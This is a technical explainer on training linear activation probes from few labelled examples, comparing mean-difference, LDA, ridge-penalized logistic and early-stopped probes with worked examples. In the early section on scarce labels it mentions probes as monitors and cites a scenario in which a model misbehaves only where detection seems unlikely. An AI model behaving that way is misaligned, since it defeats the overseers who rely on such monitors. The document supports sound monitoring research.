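# Regularization and dimensionality reduction for activation probes trained on few examples

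## Why probes overfit when labels are few

An activation probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as deception, spam or the truth of a statement, from a language model's internal state. To train a probe, a researcher runs text through the model, stores the numbers it computes along the way, and fits the classifier to those numbers. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers use probes to study what a model represents, and developers use them to monitor models with little extra computation.

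A simple probe has one weight for each dimension of the model's internal state, usually thousands in total, but may be trained on only a few dozen labelled examples. It can then overfit, classifying every training example correctly but doing little better than guessing on new text. The usual remedies are regularization, which restricts the values the weights can take, and dimensionality reduction, which leaves fewer weights to learn.

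### From text to labelled activations

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. As von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, set it out, each layer computes one update from an attention block, which draws on other tokens, and another from a feed-forward block, and adds both to the vector it received:

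x(next layer) = x(this layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation h, which has d entries. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096.

To build a training set, a researcher needs texts with known labels and a rule for choosing the token and layer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write short statements that were indisputably true or false. They ran each statement through LLaMA-2-13B and kept the residual stream at layer 15 over the closing punctuation mark, so each statement gave one vector with one label. They chose this location because swapping activations between runs on a true and a false statement had shown that this region affects the model's true-or-false output.

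Von Rütte and colleagues worked with whole conversations, taking the first 16 tokens of the assistant's reply and giving each token the reply's label. Their 384 training texts per concept therefore yield over 6,000 vectors, but the 16 vectors from one reply share a topic and style, so they provide much less information than 16 separate replies. The linear baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead averages over tokens. Below, n is the number of independent labelled examples, regardless of how tokens are selected or combined.

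Labels can be scarce because people have to write them. Von Rütte and colleagues attribute the field's long concentration on truthfulness largely to a benchmark that came with labels, so researchers did not have to annotate data themselves. Labels are harder to get when the behaviour almost never happens. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a developer who has plenty of records of a model behaving well and perhaps one to three confirmed records of it misbehaving. Safety training may have worked, or the model may misbehave only where detection seems unlikely. In their spam experiment they trained probes on as few as one positive example against 1,750 negatives. In the main runs they set no positive examples aside for tuning, because a developer with so few would need them all for training.

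### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe consists of a direction w and a threshold. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by the matching entry of w, adds up the products to get a score, w·h, and classifies the concept as present when the score exceeds the threshold. The probes compared below all have this form but differ in how w is computed.

The cheapest choice is the mean-difference direction. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊, average the negatives to get μ₋, and subtract:

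Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋

When the threshold is halfway between the two means, this probe assigns each activation to the class with the closer mean, a rule called nearest centroid.

Logistic regression searches for w instead. It turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where b sets the threshold, and chooses w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With labels y of +1 and −1, that amounts to minimizing the average loss

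L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)))

An example far from the boundary on the correct side adds almost nothing to this sum, while one on the wrong side adds more the farther it is from the boundary.

The means leave out how activations scatter. The within-class covariance records it:

Σ_W = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ(yᵢ))(hᵢ − μ(yᵢ))ᵀ

Here μ(yᵢ) is the mean of example i's class. The diagonal entries of this d-by-d matrix give the variance of each coordinate around its class mean, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts the mean difference to w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, which gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

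To compare probes, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = P(w·h₊ > w·h₋)

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The metric doesn't use a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't affect it.

### Perfect scores on random labels

A probe that reproduces every label exactly solves Hw = y, where the rows of H are the n training activations and y lists their labels. This gives n equations in d unknowns. If n is at most d and no row is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for every possible y. A threshold adds one more unknown, so the probe can fit any labels on up to d + 1 points, provided the points are in general position. For this many points, that means none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others.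 Two identical activations with opposite labels would violate this condition.

If 100 random points in 4,096 dimensions are labelled by coin toss, a linear probe can fit the labels without error. This is true for every one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible labellings.

Separating the training points does not require a search. Suppose there are 100 points with 4,096 coordinates each, and every coordinate is an independent standard normal draw. The dot product of a point with itself is then close to 4,096, while the dot product of two different points is typically about 64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Let w be the sum of all the points, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). A training point's score is its dot product with w. This includes the point's product with itself, which takes the sign of its label, plus 99 products with other points, which together typically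 come to about 640 in size. All 100 points therefore land on the correct side by a wide margin. A new point's score includes only products with other points, so its sign is random. With 50 points per class, w is the mean-difference direction multiplied by 50, so even the simplest probe gets a perfect training score on meaningless labels.

Labels can remain perfectly separable even when the number of examples, n, somewhat exceeds the number of dimensions, d. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that the proportion of labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate falls to one half only at n = 2d, which is 8,192 examples for d = 4,096. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended this result for normally distributed data. When 90% of the labels fall in one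 class, separation remains almost certain until d/n drops to about 0.255, or roughly 16,000 examples at this width. Even more examples are needed if the labels depend on the data. Datasets of rare misbehaviour, which have unbalanced classes, are therefore more prone to separation than balanced ones. Real activations are not normally distributed, but Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, also report that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable.

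When labels are few, training accuracy is useless as evidence that a probe has found anything, so the probe must be tested on examples kept out of training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) shuffled the labels before fitting a probe to 1,024-dimensional activations, and the probe's held-out accuracy was 0.4875 and its AUROC 0.4816, about what guessing would give. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter check, a control task that gives each word type a random label. A word keeps the same label wherever it appears, so a probe with enough capacity can memorize the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity means that the probe's own capacity might explain its success on the real task.

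Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training set correctly can put it in different classes. When n is at most d, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because adding it with either label still leaves a separable set. This result matters more for choosing a method, because the training labels alone don't determine how a probe classifies new text. The prediction also depends on the rule for picking one separator among many. Cover set aside the tendency of real categories to cluster and the tendency of some training algorithms to place the boundary midway between the classes, both of which practical probes depend on.

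### Logistic regression without a penalty

The logistic loss has no minimum on separable data. Suppose some w and b put every training example on the correct side with yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) = 1, so the average loss is 0.31. Multiplying w and b by ten moves no example across the boundary, but it lowers the loss to 0.000045. Larger multiples bring the loss closer to zero without ever reaching it. Candès and Sur recount that a finite solution exists only if the two classes overlap, meaning that no hyperplane can divide them even if some points are allowed to lie on it.

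Software still returns an answer, because it stops somewhere. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights are heading. After t steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly moving the weights downhill on the loss,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the max-margin direction, the one that separates the training classes with the widest gap. The length of w grows forever, but its direction settles, and very slowly: the error shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. Meanwhile the loss on new data can climb, since a confident mistake costs more as the weights lengthen. An "unregularized logistic probe" is in practice a probe whose direction depends on when the program happened to stop.

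The max-margin direction is not inherently bad. It would match the mean difference if the 100 points in the example were exactly perpendicular to each other and equally long, with 50 in each class. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the two methods give different directions.

### Signal and noise in a learned direction

Let v be the direction, of length 1, that unlimited labels would reveal. Any direction learned from a finite sample splits into a part along v, of length α, and a part perpendicular to v, of length σ, which reflects the accidents of the sample. Gao and colleagues use this split to analyse logistic probes. The cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the ideal one is

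α / √(α² + σ²)

so the ratio of α to σ is what counts. Multiplying w by a constant changes both lengths equally and leaves the ranking of new examples as it was. A penalty that merely shortened the weights would achieve nothing for AUROC; it has to turn them.

The arithmetic is simple for the mean difference, Δμ. Suppose activations scatter around their class means with standard deviation 1 in every dimension, the true means are 4 apart, and the classes are equal in size. Then α is about 4. Each of the d = 4,096 coordinates of Δμ has an error with variance 4/n, and together these errors give Δμ a perpendicular part of length about 2√(d/n).

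| Labelled examples, n | Noise part, σ | Cosine with ideal direction | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28.6 | 0.14 | 100% | 61% |
| 100 | 12.8 | 0.30 | 100% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.70 | over 99% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.95 | 98% | 97% |

The ideal direction would score 97.7% on new data. A probe trained on 100 labels classifies every training example correctly but gets more than a quarter of new examples wrong, even though the concept is clearly present in the activations. The error in each coordinate is small, but these errors add up across very many coordinates. Two such probes trained on separate sets of 100 examples would barely resemble each other, with a cosine of about 0.09 by Gao and colleagues' approximation, α²/(α² + σ²).

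Variation in real activations is concentrated in fewer directions than in this idealized case, so the figures should not be used as forecasts. The dependence on n relative to d still seems to hold. When Gao and colleagues subsampled real training sets in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the median rank correlation between a predictor based on their theory and the rise in held-out accuracy was 0.86.

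Every remedy tries to reduce σ without losing α, and there are four main approaches. Marks and Tegmark favour the mean difference alone, which requires estimating only two averages. Gao and colleagues prefer a logistic probe with a ridge penalty, which penalizes the squared length of w with a strength λ that they tune. Stopping training early constrains the probe in a related way. A third approach corrects the mean difference with Σ_W after shrinkage, which mixes the noisy covariance estimate with a simpler one. A fourth reduces d before fitting, commonly with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which activations vary most. These approaches are often combined. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes its concept directions from the mean difference, then measures accuracy with an LDA correction within the top 200 principal components.

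The mean difference has no setting to tune, which is a large advantage when labels are few. Other methods can use information that the mean difference ignores, but they must estimate more from the same few examples or choose a setting without labels to check it on. Researchers disagree about whether a well-regularized probe can match or beat the mean difference when n is small.

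## The case for using the mean difference alone

The mean difference is computed from two averages and has no setting to tune, so every labelled example can go into training. It also needs no matrix inverse, whereas LDA must invert a covariance matrix that has no inverse when n is below d. Supporters of Δμ also argue that when labels are few, anything more elaborate mostly fits noise, and researchers have proved this for one simple kind of data.

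### Accuracy from n labelled examples

Suppose the positive class has mean m and the negative class has mean −m, so the midpoint is at the origin and the true mean difference is 2m. Activations scatter normally around their class mean, and σ now stands for their standard deviation, the same in all d directions. With n examples split evenly between the classes, half the mean difference equals the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1:

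ŵ = ½Δμ = (1/n) Σ yᵢhᵢ = m + (σ/√n) g

Here g is a vector of d independent standard normal draws. The probe labels a new activation h = ym + σz correctly when y(ŵ·h) is positive. For a fixed ŵ, y(ŵ·h) is normal with mean ŵ·m and standard deviation σ‖ŵ‖, so the accuracy is Φ(ŵ·m / (σ‖ŵ‖)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

When d is large, chance has little effect on either part of that fraction. The product ŵ·m is close to ‖m‖². The squared length of g is close to d, so ‖ŵ‖² is close to ‖m‖² + dσ²/n. Substituting both gives

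accuracy ≈ Φ( ‖m‖² / (σ√(‖m‖² + dσ²/n)) )

The table works this out for d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖m‖ = 4.

| Labelled examples, n | Noise term, dσ²/n | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 76% | 0.84 |
| 32 | 128 | 91% | 0.97 |
| 128 | 32 | 99% | over 0.99 |

Four examples per class are enough for 76% accuracy, even though the noise term is 32 times ‖m‖². Estimating the midpoint as well lowers average accuracy only slightly, to about 74% at n = 8, and doesn't change AUROC.

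These figures depend heavily on how far apart the classes are. The means here are 8 standard deviations apart, twice the distance in the earlier example. At the shorter distance, the probe would need about 140 examples to reach 76%. When the noise term dominates, accuracy depends on ‖m‖²√n / (σ²√d), so halving the distance multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly 16.

The mean difference, Δμ, is also less accurate in high dimensions, but no other method does better on data like this. The formula contains d only in the ratio d/n, so doubling the dimension cancels the benefit of doubling the number of labels. With the same two classes in 64 dimensions, eight examples would give 99.9% accuracy instead of 76%.

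### When the best penalty is infinite

Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) proved this for the same two-class model in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, letting n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. They compared trained classifiers with the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest error achievable from the same n examples when everything about the data distribution except the class means is known. The label-weighted average ŵ reaches this error exactly.

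They then trained linear classifiers with a ridge penalty. When the classes were equal in size, more regularization always helped, so the best λ was infinite. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction turns towards Δμ, so the best ridge classifier in this setting is the mean difference. This result holds for any convex loss with a finite second derivative at zero, which includes the logistic loss and the square loss, (1 − yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))². Simulations at d = 1,000 matched the formulas closely. With almost no penalty, the error of the square loss peaked near n = d, where the equations Hw = y only just have a solution. A larger λ removed the peak.

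When activations scatter equally in all directions around their class means, and the midpoint between those means is known, the label-weighted average contains all the information the training set has about m. The positions of individual points around their class mean are noise. The points nearest the boundary determine a max-margin probe's direction, so the probe picks up error that averaging would have cancelled.

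The proof also assumes that every direction for m is equally likely in advance. A researcher who knew that the concept involved only a few coordinates could improve on the average by ignoring the others.

### Unequal classes

Mignacco and colleagues found that when one class is larger than the other, the best λ is finite rather than infinite. Even at this λ, classifiers trained with the square or logistic loss have a higher error than the Bayes-optimal classifier. With infinite λ, the classifier puts every example in the larger class, and in their calculations this happened even when the smaller class held 49.9% of the examples.

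The threshold causes this failure because the penalty applies to w but not to b. When w has shrunk to almost nothing, b decides every case. A very large λ can fail in practice even with equal classes, because finite datasets behave as though they were slightly unbalanced. The label-weighted average avoids the problem if the researcher sets its threshold separately, and with the best threshold it still reaches the Bayes-optimal error. Someone who wants the mean difference should therefore compute it directly rather than run logistic regression with a very large penalty.

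Imbalance does hurt Δμ in another way. The label-weighted average relies on knowing the midpoint. Without it, the researcher must estimate each class mean from that class alone, and the smaller class supplies most of the error. In the accuracy formula, n₊ positives and n₋ negatives are worth only

n_eff = 4 / (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

balanced examples. One positive and 1,750 negatives, the extreme case in Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, are worth about four balanced examples. With the values of d, σ and m used in the table, the expected AUROC is about 0.76. Two more positives would raise it to about 0.88, while any number of extra negatives would leave it almost unchanged.

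### Heavy tails

The result that infinite regularization is best also depends on the data being normally distributed. In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) gave each data point its own randomly drawn variance, so that most points lie close to their class mean and a few lie very far away, while the overall covariance is the same as in the normal case. With square loss, the best λ was finite even for classes of equal size, and it depended on n/d. As they made the tails lighter, the best λ grew without limit for equal classes, in agreement with the earlier result, but levelled off at a finite value for unequal ones.

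A plain average gives a distant, noisy example the same weight as a typical one. In one of the tested distributions, weighting each example by the inverse of its variance would halve the variance of the average, the same reduction as doubling the number of labels. A ridge fit with finite λ partly makes this correction, because under square loss it gives long vectors less weight. How much Δμ loses by weighting examples equally on a real model therefore depends on how much the noise in its activations varies from one example to the next.

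### Square loss and the path from LDA to the mean difference

Mai and Liao (2020), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, compared loss functions for separating two normal classes with an arbitrary shared covariance matrix, when n and d are large and comparable. Square loss gave the lowest error at every ratio of n to d, both without a penalty, among solutions that exist, and with the ideal ridge penalty for each loss.

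When n is far larger than d, logistic loss should do best, because it is the maximum-likelihood choice and the logistic formula gives the true class probabilities for such data. With fewer examples, logistic regression still recovers the right direction on average, but its estimate varies more from sample to sample.

With a ridge penalty, the square-loss direction is proportional to

(λI + Σ̂_W)⁻¹ Δμ

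where Σ̂_W is the within-class covariance estimated from the training set and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is LDA, if the inverse exists. As λ goes to infinity, the identity matrix dominates and the direction becomes Δμ. In this model, then, the choice among probes comes down to choosing a point on the path from LDA to the mean difference, and a logistic probe cannot beat the best point. The theorem supports Δμ only in part, because with unequal variances the best point may lie somewhere in the middle.

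Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, later found a limit to the optimality of square loss. They built each data point from independent factors, a few of which shift with the class label while the rest are noise. If the label-carrying factors are normally distributed within each class, the training and test errors match those for normal data with the same means and covariances, regardless of how the noise factors are distributed. If the label-carrying factors have another distribution, this equivalence fails and square loss is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. A classifier trained with square loss performs as if trained on normal data with the same means and covariances, so it cannot exploit the shape of the distribution. Δμ uses even less information because it depends only on the means.

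This exception could matter for language models, where a feature representing a concept might be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. However, *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) tested its formulas on real data and found that Gaussian mixtures were a good surrogate for real classification tasks. The theory is a reasonable guide to which methods to try, but it can't determine which of two closely matched methods will work better on a particular model.

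### How much the direction changes between samples

If a researcher draws a new training set, how different will the new direction be? Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this for concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen inputs. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew N random inputs as negatives, and measured variability as the sum of the variances of the direction's coordinates. For the mean difference, the result is exact:

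total variance = tr(Σ₀) / N

Here Σ₀ is the covariance of the random inputs, and its trace, tr(Σ₀), is the sum of the variances of their coordinates. Doubling N halves the variance.

Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the trained direction also falls as 1/N for logistic regression with a ridge penalty and for a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, the loss behind support vector machines. The proofs apply as N becomes large and need further assumptions, including that the trained direction converges. Their experiments covered image, tabular, text and vision-language models, among them BERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. For each N between 10 and 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 directions from separate random draws and found that their spread fell roughly as 1/N throughout.

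The mean difference followed the rule most closely. For logistic regression on one layer of CLIP, an image-and-text model, the best-fitting curve for the variance was 6.72/N + 0.0788. At N = 300 the first term is 0.022, so most of the remaining variance comes from the constant term, which extra negatives don't reduce. On tabular data, the mean difference also had the lowest variability for a given amount of computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an earlier measurement in which computing it was about 46 times faster than training a classifier.

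These results give only limited support for Δμ. All the linear methods improve at the same rate, so any advantage is in the constants and the computing time. The variance measure also depends on the length of w, so a stronger penalty, which shortens w, lowers the measured variance even if the direction is no steadier. A stable direction can still classify poorly, and the study does not settle whether these directions do.

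For rare concepts, the most important limitation of the 1/N formula is that it leaves out the error from the concept examples, because the analysis holds them fixed. If the concept examples are also a random sample, with size n₊ and the same covariance as the negatives, the total variance is tr(Σ₀)(1/n₊ + 1/N). With one concept example and 1,750 negatives, the concept example accounts for over 99.9% of that variance. In separate experiments in the same study, adding concept examples generally made the direction steadier.

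### Directions in which both classes vary widely

The main objection to Δμ is that it ignores the within-class covariance. Text length, topic or formatting may move activations a long way in both classes, and a small sample will rarely balance these differences exactly. Δμ then contains a large accidental component along those directions, and new activations vary widely along them too, so the noise enters the score twice. Allowing for unequal variances changes the accuracy formula to

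accuracy ≈ Φ( ‖m‖² / √(mᵀΣ_W m + tr(Σ_W²)/n) )

The last term adds up the squares of the variances, so one direction with variance 100 contributes as much noise as 10,000 directions with variance 1. In *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021) proved an error bound with the same two terms. They also found that a least-squares classifier with no penalty can beat the average when a few directions vary far more than the rest and the concept lies mostly outside them. For classes that spread equally in every direction, the advice is to use the average instead.

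Dividing out the variance can reduce accuracy when n is small, even with the true covariance. Suppose the concept lies along one direction with a standard deviation of 10, the class means lie 20 units either side of their midpoint, and the other 4,095 directions have a standard deviation of 1. With eight training examples, Δμ classifies over 97% of new activations correctly, while LDA with the exact covariance classifies about 57% correctly. LDA divides the weight on the concept's direction by 100 but leaves the other weights unchanged, and in those directions the estimated mean difference is only noise.

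Minsker and colleagues generalized this result. When d is at least n and the covariance is unknown, the average, unlike LDA, has the best possible worst-case error, up to constants. The worst case is the least favourable concept direction, so LDA could still do better on a particular concept. When n is far larger than d, they found that LDA outperforms the average for any concept that either method can learn reliably.

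In practice, a researcher with few labels doesn't know the covariance either. For d = 4,096, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The deviations of 32 examples from their two class means span at most 30 directions, so the estimated variance along the other 4,066 is zero. A small sample may still reveal the few directions with the largest variance, but it gives little information about the many where the variance is only moderately high.

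## The case for a logistic probe with a tuned penalty or early stopping

Without estimating a covariance matrix, a logistic probe with a ridge penalty can put less weight on directions in which both classes vary widely. The penalty strength, λ, sets how much less. As λ grows very large, the probe's direction approaches the mean difference, Δμ, so tuning λ means choosing from a range of directions that includes Δμ. Stopping gradient descent early offers nearly the same range.

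### The ridge path

The penalized probe minimizes

L(w, b) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where L is the average logistic loss. The penalty applies to w but not to b. As long as both classes are present, a finite solution exists for every positive λ, even on separable data. At that solution the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

λw = (1/n) Σ yᵢpᵢhᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the fitted probe gives to the wrong label for example i. The derivative with respect to b is also zero, which forces the pᵢ of the positives and the pᵢ of the negatives to add up to the same total. Call that total nS. Then

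w = (S/λ) (weighted mean of positives − weighted mean of negatives)

with weights proportional to pᵢ. Every ridge logistic probe is therefore a difference between two class means, and λ only determines how unevenly the examples count.

Suppose λ is very large. The weights w shrink towards zero, so the probe gives every example the same probability of being positive, and b settles where that probability equals π, the share of positives in the training set. Each positive then has pᵢ = 1 − π and each negative has pᵢ = π. All examples within a class count equally, S is π(1 − π), and

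w ≈ π(1 − π) Δμ / λ

The direction is Δμ, though the researcher still has to set the threshold separately.

As λ falls, the probe becomes confident about the examples it classifies easily. Their pᵢ drop and they lose influence. While the scores are still small, expanding the logistic function to first order gives a direction proportional to

(rI + Σ̂_W)⁻¹ Δμ, with r = λ / (π(1 − π))

As r increases, the probe moves from LDA toward the mean difference, just as a square-loss probe does when its penalty increases. When the classes are the same size, r is 4λ. If r is 100, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight in the mean difference, a direction with variance 100 keeps half, and a direction with variance 10,000 keeps 1%. A moderate λ reduces the weight on the few high-variance directions that can add most of the noise to Δμ, and barely changes the others.

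On separable data, the direction of the ridge-penalized logistic solution approaches the max-margin direction as λ goes to zero. Soudry and colleagues credit this result to Rosset and co-authors, who proved it in 2004. At any fixed positive λ, the solution is generally not the max-margin one.

Four points in two dimensions can show the whole path. The positives are (1, 3) and (1, −1), and the negatives are (−1, 1) and (−1, −3). The first coordinate carries the concept. The second might be text length, which is unrelated to the concept but happens to be higher on average among these positives. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so Δμ points 45° away from the concept's axis. The widest gap between the classes lies exactly along that axis, so lowering λ from infinity to zero turns the probe 45°, from Δμ to the concept's axis.

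The best λ in this example is zero, because the irrelevant coordinate varies a lot and the relevant one has no noise. Mignacco and colleagues proved that the best λ is infinite in the opposite case, where scatter is equal in all directions and the classes are the same size. Real activations fall somewhere between, and a researcher who tunes λ does not have to decide in advance which case is closer. If the range of λ includes large enough values, a ridge probe ranks new examples worse than Δμ only when the researcher picks λ badly.

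That argument has two gaps. Choosing λ well requires labels, which may be scarce. Many pipelines also standardize each coordinate before fitting, so a strongly penalized probe no longer approaches the raw Δμ direction.

### Gradient descent starts along the mean difference

Gradient descent that starts from w = 0 and b = 0 gives every example a probability of one half, so the first step of size η moves w to

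(η/2) (πμ₊ − (1 − π)μ₋)

If the researcher has subtracted the overall training mean from the activations, this equals ηπ(1 − π)Δμ, the strong-penalty solution with λ = 1/η. Later steps give less weight to examples that the probe already classifies confidently, and the direction drifts towards the max-margin one.

Centring the activations matters when the classes are unequal in size. With 1% positives and no centring, the first gradient step is −0.49η times the overall mean plus 0.0099η times Δμ, so the overall mean dominates the step unless Δμ is about 50 times as long. Starting b at log(π/(1 − π)) instead of zero also removes the overall-mean term.

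The natural penalty to compare with stopping after t steps of size η is λ = 1/(ηt). The table compares the two methods on the four points, using very small steps. Each entry is the angle between the probe and the concept's axis.

| λ, or 1/(ηt) | Ridge probe | Early-stopped probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45° | 45° |
| 10 | 42° | 44° |
| 1 | 28° | 32° |
| 0.1 | 10° | 9° |
| 0.01 | 5° | 4° |

The two columns never differ by more than 5° here. They also cross: early stopping stays closer to Δμ at first, then turns faster.

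Under square loss, early stopping distinguishes more sharply than ridge between the directions it fits and the ones it mostly ignores. Along a principal direction of the training activations with variance s, ridge recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the weight that an unpenalized fit would give, while gradient descent in small steps recovers 1 − exp(−s/λ) at the matching time. When s is a tenth of λ, both recover a little over 9%. When s equals λ, ridge recovers 50% and early stopping 63%. When s is ten times λ, ridge recovers 91% and early stopping more than 99.9%.

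### How far the theory guarantees the match

The tightest results are for square loss. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the risk of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at the matching λ. The bound holds at every stopping time and requires no assumptions about the features.

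Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared early stopping with ridge on every linear regression problem in which the true relation is linear and the features meet certain independence conditions. The excess risk of early stopping, meaning its risk above the lowest possible, was never more than a constant factor larger than that of ridge. On some problems ridge was worse by a power of n, even with the best possible λ. This may happen because a penalty strong enough to suppress noise in the weak directions also biases the strong ones. For example, ridge shrinks the coefficient by 9% in a direction whose variance is ten times λ. The result is a reason to consider early stopping on its own merits, but the proof is for square loss and numerical targets and may not carry over to a logistic probe.

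The general guarantee is looser for logistic loss. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved that for any smooth convex loss, with a small enough step size and λ = 1/(ηt), the early-stopped weights and the ridge weights are at most 45° apart and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. Nobody can improve on this result without further assumptions, because on some convex problems the two paths end at different points.

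An angle of 45° is large enough to lower a probe's score from 97.7%, the best direction's score, to about 92% in the first section's idealized example. On separable data, though, the two paths agree in direction at both ends. Both start along Δμ if the activations are centred, and both end at the max-margin direction. The weight vectors can still differ in length, which affects only the probe's probabilities. Wu and colleagues constructed a two-point dataset on which the distance between the two vectors grows without limit, although the angle between them goes to zero.

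The same work argues directly for early stopping. It assumes normally distributed activations and labels drawn at random from a logistic rule, so even the ideal probe makes errors. The training set is still separable because d is at least n. If gradient descent runs forever, the logistic loss on new data goes to infinity and the probabilities stay wrong by a fixed amount. If it stops at the right time, both the loss and the error rate approach the best possible values as n grows. For one class of these problems, any probe that fits every training label needs a number of examples exponential in the desired precision, while an early-stopped probe needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with d = 2,000 and n = 1,000, the error on new data was low partway through training and rose once the probe had fitted all the labels.

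These results apply best to concepts with noisy labels, such as harassment or sarcasm, on which annotators disagree. They are less relevant to clean concepts, such as whether a city is in a given country. The "right moment" also depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the theorem describes gradient descent with an ideally tuned stopping time but doesn't give a rule for choosing that time.

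A simpler derivation comes from Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*. If gradient descent starts at zero with a small enough step size, then after T steps its weights w_T satisfy

L(w_T) − L(z) ≤ (‖z‖² − ‖w_T − z‖²) / (2ηT)

for every vector z. A short z makes the right-hand side small, so early-stopped weights must fit the training data nearly as well as any short vector does. A ridge solution satisfies a similar inequality. From this, Paik and colleagues derived a bound on the excess risk that grows with √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and matches the bound for ridge. The bound covers logistic regression, but for d = 4,096 and n = 100 the square root is 6.4, so it promises little to a researcher with few labels. A version that uses the total variance of the activations instead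 of d can be tighter when that variance is small. Their simulations, with independent normal features, are more encouraging. For logistic regression the early-stopped and ridge solutions had closely matching losses, risks and weights, both when n exceeded d and when it did not.

Other recent guarantees don't cover small training sets. In *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design*, Chen and Mazumdar (2026) proved that gradient descent converges quickly to the neighbourhood of the true weights, but only when n exceeds a multiple of d log n that grows with the sixth power of the true weights' length. Their *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (2026) deals with the unpenalized solution, which almost never exists when n is below a multiple of d times the true weights' length. When it does exist, their calculations suggest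 that its weights are too long by an amount proportional to d/n, which would make the probe overconfident. A probe trained on tens of labels in thousands of dimensions is far outside the range of both results, and the researcher has to limit the fit in some way.

The guarantees are for plain gradient descent on a model without the intercept b. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, tend towards a different direction. Treating b as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1 also changes the limit, because the procedure then favours small values of b as well as short w. A probe trained with Adam and stopped early may be good, but it may not lie near the ridge path.

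### What C means in scikit-learn

Many researchers fit probes with scikit-learn, a Python library whose logistic regression has a setting C instead of λ. It minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)))

The loss here is a sum over examples. Dividing by Cn turns it into an average and gives the objective used above, with

λ = 1/(Cn)

A smaller C means a stronger penalty, and the same C means a different penalty at each n.

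| Labelled examples, n | λ at C = 1 (the default) | λ at C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

A plot of accuracy against n at fixed C therefore combines the effects of more labels and a weaker penalty. It makes sense to weaken the penalty as labels accumulate, but a fixed C may weaken it too quickly. The stopping time in Paik and colleagues' bound corresponds to a λ that falls as 1/√n, so 100 times as many labels would cut λ by a factor of 10, whereas a fixed C cuts it by a factor of 100.

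With unequal classes, n is not the most informative number. The quantity r, which decides how much weight the high-variance directions keep, becomes

r = (1/C) (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

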